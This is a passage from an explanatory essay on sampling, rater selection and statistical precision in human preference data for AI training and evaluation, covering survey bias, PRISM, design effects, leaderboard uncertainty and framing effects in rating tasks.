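We can check the formula with ten users. Five like an answer and five don't, so the true approval rate is 50%. Three of those who like it click, as does one of those who don't, so the approval rate in the data is 75%. Here $f$ is 0.4, the square root is 1.22, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.41. The last three multiply to 0.25, which is the 25-point error in the data. The formula is exact however the data were collected, as long as the recorded answers are true.

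Suppose that 1 million of a chatbot's 1 billion users click once each. Then $f$ is 0.001 and the square root is 31.6. With a correlation of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. If half of all users like the answer, about 58% of the clicks will be favorable.

How many randomly chosen users would do as well? The typical error of a random sample of size $n$ from a very large population is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Setting that equal to the error above gives the effective sample size:

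$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{1}{0.000025} \approx 40$$

A million clicks are therefore about as informative as 40 users picked at random, provided that all 40 answer.

A correlation of 0.005 matters here because correlations can't get large when so few people take part. If half of all users like the answer and one in a thousand clicks, $\rho$ would be only 0.032 even if every click came from a satisfied user. A $\rho$ of 0.005 means that 116 of every 100,000 satisfied users click, compared with 84 of every 100,000 dissatisfied ones, which is a fairly ordinary difference in eagerness. If ten times as many people clicked and the ratio of 116 to 84 stayed the same, the error would still be 8 points and the effective sample size would still be 40. To improve the estimate, the developer has to bring the two groups' click rates closer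 together.

The value of 0.005 is an assumption here. It comes from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential race, which Meng used to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Meng could calculate the correlation because the election result gave the true vote. Nobody can calculate it from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample took part. A developer with a million clicks would need an outside measurement, such as a random sample of 1,000 users that it works hard to reach. If nearly all of them answered, that sample would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 8 for the clicks.

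The correlation also varies by question. If people who enjoy praise are also more likely to click, a million clicks might be a good guide to whether code ran but a bad one to whether the tone was right. A reward model learns about code and tone together, so no single effective sample size describes its training data.

### Two very large surveys that were wrong

In 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of doses.

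| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Random addresses with a known email or phone number | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited from random postal addresses, with tablets for people who were offline | 4 points |

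In April 2021 the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. Even allowing for a 5% error in the CDC's own figures, the survey's estimate for May would be at least 14 points too high.

The makeup of the samples explains some of the error. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey had too few of them by nearly 20 points even after weighting. But the Household Pulse weighted its respondents by education and race and still overstated uptake by more than ten points, so the people who replied must have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Bradley and colleagues suspect political partisanship and rural residence. They also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data by only age and gender, roughly imitating the Facebook survey. The result overstated uptake by 2 points, while Facebook's own estimate at the time was 11 points too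 high, so recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting.

The third survey's accuracy did not come from its small size. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC figure.

Bias in a group of respondents doesn't necessarily cancel out when their answers are used for comparisons. The two big surveys were a few points too high in January and far too high by May, so they exaggerated the rise as well as the level. AI developers rely on such comparisons when they show the same population of voters an old and a new model. If the new model has more of something that voters like more than other users do, such as longer answers, the vote will overstate the improvement. Most preferences have no equivalent of the CDC's count that would reveal the error.

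### Who rates AI output

Much rating work goes to crowdworkers on platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or to the workforces of contractors such as Scale AI. A 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues summarises research in which crowdworkers were younger and more educated than the general population, had lower incomes, and spent more time at home and more time alone. The last two traits could affect how raters judge a chatbot that offers company, and balancing raters by age and gender will not remove that effect.

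Through outsourcing, people in poorer countries do much of the labelling for models that mostly serve educated people in richer ones. Eckman and colleagues report that 22% of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi.

There is evidence that labellers' traits affect their labels. Age and education influence whether people see a Wikipedia comment as an attack, and conservative labellers flag anti-Black language less often. In two studies, models made different predictions depending on whether they were trained on labels from women or men, or from Asian or white labellers. However, many datasets don't record who the labellers were, and some crowdworkers give false details about themselves to protect their privacy.

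Opt-in samples are sometimes more accurate than randomly recruited ones. In a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison included in the course slides, opt-in samples missed 20 known benchmarks by an average of 5.8 to 8.1 points, while Pew's own randomly recruited panel missed by 7.8. Random selection helps, but so many people refuse or drop out afterwards that a carefully managed opt-in sample can do better.

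Less is known about leaderboard voters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe the users of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as a narrow community that asks mainly about coding and other tasks. They used the same method to rank models from Arena votes and from their own participants' scores. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with the PRISM participants, and some open models did better. Differences between the two groups of people may explain this, but the groups also asked about different things, and the researchers instructed the models in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer.

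### What PRISM found about disagreement

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset to record who was judging the models. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. For the United Kingdom and the United States they used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, with a quota of at least 300 people each. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. In some conversations with the models, participants could discuss anything, and in others they discussed their values or a controversy.

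The "census-representative" samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but everyone in them had joined a platform for paid online studies. The matching can't correct for how these people differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and gender. The full dataset also includes only English speakers and still leans white, Western and educated.

People's backgrounds influenced what they talked about, though not overwhelmingly. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Most topics drew a mixed group, so researchers could compare reactions to nearly identical messages. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and people still preferred different answers.

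The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed a good deal about the top ten. Rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr ranked high for controversial topics but much lower when people could ask about anything.

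Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer's choice of model. They repeatedly drew a small group from the US sample, let it choose the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole sample better, but suited participants who were not white less well. A developer would therefore have reason to object to an all-white panel if they cared about how minorities fare, but not if they aimed at the average American. Even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

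Recruiting a wide range of people achieves little if the answers they compare are all alike. According to *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, the usual ways of generating candidate answers produce texts so similar that people's choices between them can't reveal how their values differ. If both answers to a question about caring for elderly parents put personal freedom first, a rater who puts family duty first has no way to show it. The researchers instead prompted models for deliberately contrasting answers and collected 233,319 comparisons this way from raters in five countries. They found that the method made training much better at learning different groups' preferences.

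### Public input on a model's rules

Developers can also ask the public about the rules a model should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. The GPT-5 Thinking model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

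People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company then reviewed internally.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Participants supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed that change pending more research.

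The 80% measures participants' agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, not the share of humanity that approves of them. Participants never saw the rules, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's interpretation. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. OpenAI chose the requests and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Still, its reason for rejecting tailored political content is serious, because someone ranking four answers to one request sees what each would do for the person asking and has little cause to think about a million such messages reaching voters.

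A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the reasons people gave. It released about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 of the requests. Participants had rated the criteria and written many of them. In a test on 140 of the requests, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked new answers. They preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The result was similar for newcomers, so the criteria don't merely describe the tastes of the people who wrote them, though the newcomers had also volunteered for a study.

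The release also includes a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, while another criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version omits both criteria. It is easier to train on, but a developer who sees only that version won't know that people disagreed.

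### When skill and coverage of cases matter more

Many people in machine learning would object that having representative raters matters less than having examples of every kind of case and raters who judge them correctly. Eckman and colleagues concede in their course that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks.

The objection is right for tasks where an answer can be correct regardless of whether people like it. Suppose 70% of adults wrongly believe that two painkillers are safe to combine, but only 5% of pharmacists do. A model trained on the judgments of a perfect random sample of adults would learn a dangerous mistake. The same goes for legal advice, program code and translation, where the developer should choose raters by testing their skill. In these tasks the developer isn't estimating what a population thinks, so Meng's identity has no bearing on who should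 rate.

Developers should also oversample rare cases that matter. If one conversation in a thousand includes a hint of suicidal intent, 5,000 pairs drawn in proportion to use will contain about five such conversations. That is far too few to learn from, so the developer should collect hundreds. Doing so conflicts with representative sampling only if the developer then reports an average over all the pairs as if it described ordinary use.

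The objection fails for judgments about what is offensive, what counts as politically balanced, or how warm a chatbot should be. No rater is more skilled than another at knowing what insults other people. Eckman and colleagues point out that a heterosexual majority may rate as safe anti-gay tweets that harm gay people, and more training would not give those raters the experience they lack. For these judgments, the developer needs raters from the target population, including enough from small groups to detect their views.

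Many requests call for both kinds of judgment. When an adult asks about taking a recreational drug, a pharmacologist can say which of two answers states the dangers correctly, but has no special authority on whether the chatbot should help someone who knows the dangers and wants to go ahead. A single "Which answer is better?" question combines both judgments. If the developer asks separately about accuracy and about whether the chatbot should help, it can put each question to the people whose judgment it needs.

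## How many raters and how many judgments are needed

Once a developer knows whose judgment it needs, it has to decide how much of it to collect. The first thing to work out is the *sampling error*, the chance difference between a result from some raters and items and the result from all of them. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the target population chooses the longer of two answers. If the true share is $p$ and the developer collects $n$ independent judgments, the typical size of the chance difference, called the standard error, is

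$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a share near 50% is estimated from 20,000 judgments, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is 0.7 points. Halving that margin requires four times as many judgments. This calculation leaves out any bias from who takes part, which Meng's identity describes.

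### Repeated judgments by one rater

In the running example, 400 raters make 50 judgments each, so the 20,000 judgments are not independent. Some raters like thorough answers and usually pick the longer one. If the developer happens to hire a few too many of them, each one brings that preference to 50 judgments.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike one rater's judgments are. It is the share of all the variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between raters, and it equals the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. If a single judgment has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ judgments by one rater has variance

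$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} \times \left[1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}\right]$$

The part outside the brackets is the variance that independent judgments would give. The part in brackets is the *design effect*, which comes from the $m(m-1)$ covariances between judgments by the same person. With $m = 50$ and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 20,000 judgments are therefore about as informative as 5,800 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.3 points instead of 0.7.

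An ICC of 0.05 sounds negligible. When the overall share is 50%, it means that raters' own long-run rates of choosing the longer answer have a standard deviation of 11 points, so a rater at 60% would be quite ordinary. The effect is large because each rater repeats the tendency so often. At the same ICC, other ways of organising the work give very different results:

| Raters | Judgments each | Total judgments | Worth in independent judgments |
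|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 5,800 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 6,700 |
| 800 | 50 | 40,000 | 11,600 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 13,800 |

However many judgments the 400 raters make, the total can never be equivalent to more than 400 / 0.05 = 8,000 independent judgments. An uneven workload lowers the equivalent number. If half the raters make 90 judgments and half make 10, the total is still 20,000, but it is equivalent to only about 4,000 independent judgments. Weighting the raters to correct an unbalanced sample usually reduces precision somewhat too.

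The 0.05 is an assumption, and a developer should estimate the ICC from a pilot in which raters judge overlapping sets of items. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes a model for this. Much like the model by Chew and colleagues, it separates variation due to items, raters and random noise. It yields two ICCs that are easy to confuse. The *item* ICC is the share of variation that comes from real differences between items, and a high value is good. The *labeler* ICC is the share that comes from raters' tendencies, which the design effect uses. The post treats data as unacceptable if the labeler ICC exceeds the item ICC.

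### Items are a sample too

The sample of 5,000 pairs of answers also adds chance error. In some pairs the extra length is useful detail that nearly everyone prefers, while in others it is padding. A different 5,000 pairs would have given a somewhat different result even with the same raters.

Raters and items are *crossed*: each rater judges many items, and several raters judge each item. The variance of the overall share then has three main parts:

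$$\frac{\text{rater variance}}{\text{number of raters}} + \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{number of items}} + \frac{\text{remaining variance}}{\text{number of judgments}}$$

Suppose differences between pairs account for 30% of the variation in judgments and differences between raters for 5%. In the running example, the margin of error rises from 1.3 to 1.4 points. Raters contribute 57% of the estimate's variance because there are only 400 of them, even though they differ much less than the pairs do. If the developer had spread the same number of judgments over only 200 pairs, with 100 on each, the margin would be 4 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of pairs.

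Developers can also estimate the error by resampling, which means drawing many new datasets at random from the one they have and measuring how much the result varies. They have to keep each rater's judgments together when they resample. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by using real ratings to simulate a comparison between a model that matched the raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. It looked for the smallest number of ratings that would show a statistically significant difference.

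In one of Pandita and colleagues' datasets, the same raters judged each batch of 20 social media comments. When the researchers resampled raters separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference on most measures. When they kept each batch's raters together, four of those measures needed 2,500. An evaluation that ignores which rater made which judgment can therefore report a significant difference with a fifth of the ratings it needs.

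### When each label has to be right

An overall share can be precise while the labels on individual pairs are poor. If the public splits 60/40 in favour of answer A on a pair, and four randomly chosen people vote on it, A wins 48% of the time, ties 35% of the time, and loses 18% of the time. The developer would need about 65 votes to have a 95% chance of finding the majority view. If the public splits 90/10, four votes are enough to give that chance.

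A reward model can tolerate unreliable labels because it learns from features that many pairs share. If the training data contain a thousand pairs of this kind, about 60% of the individual votes will favour the A-type answer, and the model can learn the corresponding score gap of about 0.4. This requires training on the individual votes. If the developer instead drops the ties and keeps only the winner of each remaining pair, the A-type answer wins 73% of the time, and the model learns a gap of about 1.0, which greatly overstates the preference.

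A benchmark treats each label as the correct answer. An AI judge that always picked the public's preferred answer would agree with only 73% of those labels, so it would appear to be wrong about a quarter of the time. A less accurate judge might score higher by luck.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Unofficial Google Data Science derives from the same model, shows how quickly extra votes help. The reliability of an average of $k$ votes, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items, is

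$$\frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

If the item ICC is 0.3, four votes give a reliability of 0.63, and reaching 0.9 takes 21 votes. The votes have to come from different people, because a second vote by the same rater mostly tests that rater's consistency.

### Dividing a budget

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more raters, more items or more votes per item. More raters would always be the best purchase for estimating a population's average preference if recruiting them were free. In practice each new rater needs screening and instruction, and survey researchers balance this cost against the design effect with the formula

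$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of adding a rater}}{\text{cost of one judgment}} \times \frac{1-\text{ICC}}{\text{ICC}}}$$

If adding a rater costs \$10 and a judgment costs \$0.50, the best workload at an ICC of 0.05 is about 20 judgments per rater. The original plan of 400 raters with 50 judgments each would cost \$14,000. The same money would pay for 700 raters with 20 judgments each. Those 14,000 judgments would be equivalent to about 7,200 independent ones, compared with about 5,800 for the original plan's 20,000.

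Whether to collect more items or more labels per item depends on how the developer will use the data. For training, the usual advice is to collect more items. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. They trained some on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and others on 50,000 prompts with one label each. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the best judge trained on single labels had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the best judge trained on ten labels per prompt.

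This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels came from another AI model playing randomly assigned personas, and the two versions used different training methods. With a second base model, one of the two single-label methods did slightly worse than training on ten labels (0.119 against 0.114), so the results depended on the training method as well as the number of prompts.

Evidence from human evaluations supports the same conclusion when the aim is to rank systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings each on half as many documents. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt reached a similar conclusion for large enough budgets, under particular assumptions about comparisons between two options.

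More ratings per item are worthwhile when disagreement matters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted simulated data to five real datasets and compared a model that matched human responses with a noisier one, using between 100 and 50,000 ratings in total. One or two ratings per item usually worked best when they scored the models by agreement with the most common answer, but the best number was usually above ten when they scored how closely a model reproduced the whole spread of answers. For that second measure, 1,000 ratings in total were often enough.

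Developers shouldn't copy those designs directly. For the dataset of toxic comments, the smallest design for measuring the spread had 1,000 ratings, with 120 per item, which leaves about eight comments. Eight can be enough in a simulation that adds the same proportion of noise to every item, but a real model may do well on everything except medical questions, and eight items would probably miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the results by collecting new data. Another simulation study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that with 1,000 items, one common error measure needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is far more than most evaluations collect.

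A reasonable compromise is to split the judgments. Out of 20,000, a developer could use 16,000 for training, with one vote per pair, and the other 4,000 to get 20 votes on each of 200 pairs. The developer could use the second set to see which kinds of question divide people, which isn't possible with only one vote per pair.

### Total Evaluation Error

A developer can measure every source of variation in a pilot, instead of assuming values for the ICCs, and then calculate where more spending would help most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts this approach to evaluations by AI judges and calls it Total Evaluation Error, after total survey error. The method has three steps.

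1. Have several judges score the same items under several wordings of the instructions, and repeat some of the scoring.
2. Fit a statistical model that divides the variation among items, judges, wordings, repeats and their combinations.
3. Divide each part by the number of items, judges or wordings in a proposed design to predict its error, and compare designs that cost the same.

Messing had three AI judges rate 141 items from a safety benchmark, each consisting of a request and a chatbot's response. Differences among the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only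 another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

A second test, on votes from Chatbot Arena, shows the effect of leaving these sources out. Intervals based on one AI judge and one wording should have contained the whole panel's average 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that one judge's tendencies.

The percentages for AI judges don't apply to people. They depend on how many judges share the work, and differences between judges average out far less with three judges than with 400 raters. If only three people had made all the judgments in the running example, differences between raters would make up about 99% of the variance instead of 57%. People also get tired, skim and learn as they go, so their repeated judgments vary for reasons that don't affect an AI judge.

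The tiny figure for wording is even less transferable. Messing deliberately chose wordings that set the same task, and survey respondents can react strongly to changes that look just as harmless. The figure isn't general even for AI. In a test on multiple-choice questions, one wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Messing excluded that wording, but counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. A developer who wants these percentages for human raters has to run the pilot with them.

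### How precise are rankings by votes?

A model's score on a public leaderboard is an estimate with sampling error. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. On the leaderboard's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of direct contests between two models. Reducing the margin of error to 17 points would take roughly 1,700 direct votes between them, and more if some people vote many times.

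Operators therefore publish intervals as well as scores, and two models whose intervals overlap widely should count as tied. An interval calculated by resampling individual votes will be too narrow if a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes.

Close rankings can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes affected the gap between the top models, then refitted the scores without the most influential ones. Removing two votes changed which version of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The Bradley-Terry formula gives such upsets a lot of weight. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, one loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as one win raises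 it.

Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking. Their result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Publishing intervals doesn't fully solve the problem, because on some leaderboards they found that a model that was the sole leader according to the intervals lost that status after a small removal.

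MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, and changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute the ranking's stability to the questions and the experts. But MT-bench compares only six models, and wider gaps between them would also make the ranking harder to change.

### Unequal sampling and selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes problems that intervals don't cover. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. In its data on 2 million contests, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests on some days, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. A model with a tenth of the votes has a margin of error about three times as wide. Having fewer votes doesn't bias the score by itself, but companies whose models appear more often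 also collect more of the voters' questions, which they can use for training.

Selective reporting biases scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good, because it probably reflects some luck.

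The size of this effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Messing calculates that with 27 equally good variants, luck alone would produce a gain of 45 points if each variant had about 160 votes. The gain falls to 10 points with about 3,500 votes each, the typical number when a model joins the live leaderboard.

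In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejects the 100-point figure as unrelated to Chatbot Arena. It also disputes the claim that open models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and puts their share at 40.9%. Much of the disagreement over this share is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models that have public weights but are not fully open source. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

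LMArena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that companies can still test dozens of models and hide the poor results. Luck in private testing can inflate the published score if votes from that testing count toward it. If the score uses only new votes, that inflation disappears, but the company has still picked the variant that this group of voters likes best, which may not be the best one for other users. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants. The Decoder reported that LMArena was reviewing some of the recommendations, including fairer rules for choosing which models voters see.

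### How many raters a model's prediction is worth

Developers increasingly use reward models and AI judges in place of human raters, so they need to know how many raters a model can replace. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose measuring this as the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgment predicts other people's judgments as well as the model does. The measure, first called *survey equivalence*, is now called *rater equivalence*.

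To calculate it, the developer sets aside one rater's judgment on each item and checks how often the model matches it. The developer then checks how often one other rater matches it, then the majority of three others, then of five, and so on. Suppose the public splits 80/20 on every pair, sometimes for the first answer and sometimes for the second.

| Predictor | Agreement with a new rater |
|---|---|
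| One rater | 68% |
| Majority of three | 74% |
| Majority of five | 77% |
| Always the public's majority view | 80% |

A reward model that agrees with new raters 74% of the time is therefore equivalent to three raters. Because no model could do better than 80%, this result is better than it looks.

The comparison scores the model against one rater at a time, although many developers would score it against a panel's majority vote. Resnick and colleagues argue that averaging the scores against individual raters is better when people can reasonably disagree, or when a mistake on a clear case is worse than one on a borderline case. A majority vote treats a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split the same. When a developer can look up an item's correct answer, such as a biopsy result, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against that answer instead.

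A model's rater equivalence is also higher when the human raters are careless or the developer combines their votes badly. A model that matches three raters on a typical pair cannot replace three raters on every pair in a large study, because the individual tendencies of different people partly cancel out when they judge different pairs. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers does so on all 5,000 pairs, and adding more pairs will not correct this bias.

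## Wording the question and choosing the answer options

Hiring more raters reduces chance error, but a flaw in the question affects every judgment because all the raters answer the same question. When raters compare two answers about a drug, the result can depend on whether the developer asks which is "better", "more helpful" or "less harmful", whether accuracy is a separate question, and whether there is an "equally good" button.

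### Framing effects

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording or the answer options when the substance of the question stays the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. These were the same programmes described in terms of deaths, but only 22% of this group chose the first. The difference was 50 points, and with about 150 people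 per group, chance would rarely produce one larger than 11.

Wording also affects answers in opinion surveys. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. People answer the two versions differently, even though someone who would not allow the advertisements should want them forbidden.

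There is less evidence on wording in rating work. Survey researchers advise keeping questions at or below the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, but Eckman and colleagues (2024) knew of no research on whether such rules improve labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the question. People compared clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. One clip could earn more points while the other showed better decisions, so "which is better" had two reasonable meanings. Wording the question to suggest one meaning moved choices toward it, though the change was statistically significant only for some meanings in some settings.

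Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a developer can word the question, or train the raters, so that people judge in the way the training algorithm assumes. However, when people had to apply what they had learned to a new task, one of the standards they had been taught no longer visibly affected their choices, perhaps because applying it was too tiring. The experiment used a driving game, and the researchers note that the difference between the standards mostly disappears when raters judge single chatbot answers.

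### Five versions of one rating screen

In the tweet experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, Kern and colleagues tested how the layout of a rating task affects both the labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 917 raters in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five versions of the task. Each rater judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and all raters used the same definitions and examples. In each version, the researchers collected three judgments of each of the 3,000 tweets.

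They then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each version. The models were copies of BERT, a language model often used to classify text. The researchers trained them on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them against all five versions' labels for the other 750. Each accuracy figure below is the average of the share of offensive (or hateful) tweets and the share of other tweets that the model classified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

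| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
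| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. They offer two explanations for the result but can't tell which is right. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them concentrate on the difference between hateful and merely offensive. Survey researchers know the first problem from tick-all-that-apply questions, where people often skip the later options. Asking a yes-or-no question about each option makes people consider them all, but it may also lead some to say yes to everything.

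The models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate for offensive language, but this doesn't show that single-screen labels are worse. Four of the five versions asked about hate and offence separately, and they supplied four fifths of the test labels. A model that had learned to label fewer tweets as offensive would do badly on that test even if the single-screen raters had been right. For hate speech, the single-screen models were more accurate than the models trained on labels from one of the two-screen versions. Kern and colleagues conclude that no version is clearly the best.

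They also compared the most common label for each tweet across versions, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between versions was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement arose because different people judged the tweets in each version, and three other people using an identical screen would also have disagreed somewhat. The overall rates are stronger evidence, since each is based on about 9,000 judgments.

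A chatbot developer who asks raters to tick whichever of "inaccurate", "rude" and "unsafe" apply will probably also find fewer faults than one who asks about each separately.

### What people choose when the options change

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not save everyone. Each time, they chose between two accidents that differed in up to nine respects, including the victims' age, gender and social status. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each difference. On average, people spared the young over the old, women over men and high-status people over low-status people.

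The Moral Machine website had no option for treating people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question per feature. Half had to choose which group to save, and their answers resembled the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives" of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose would save women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

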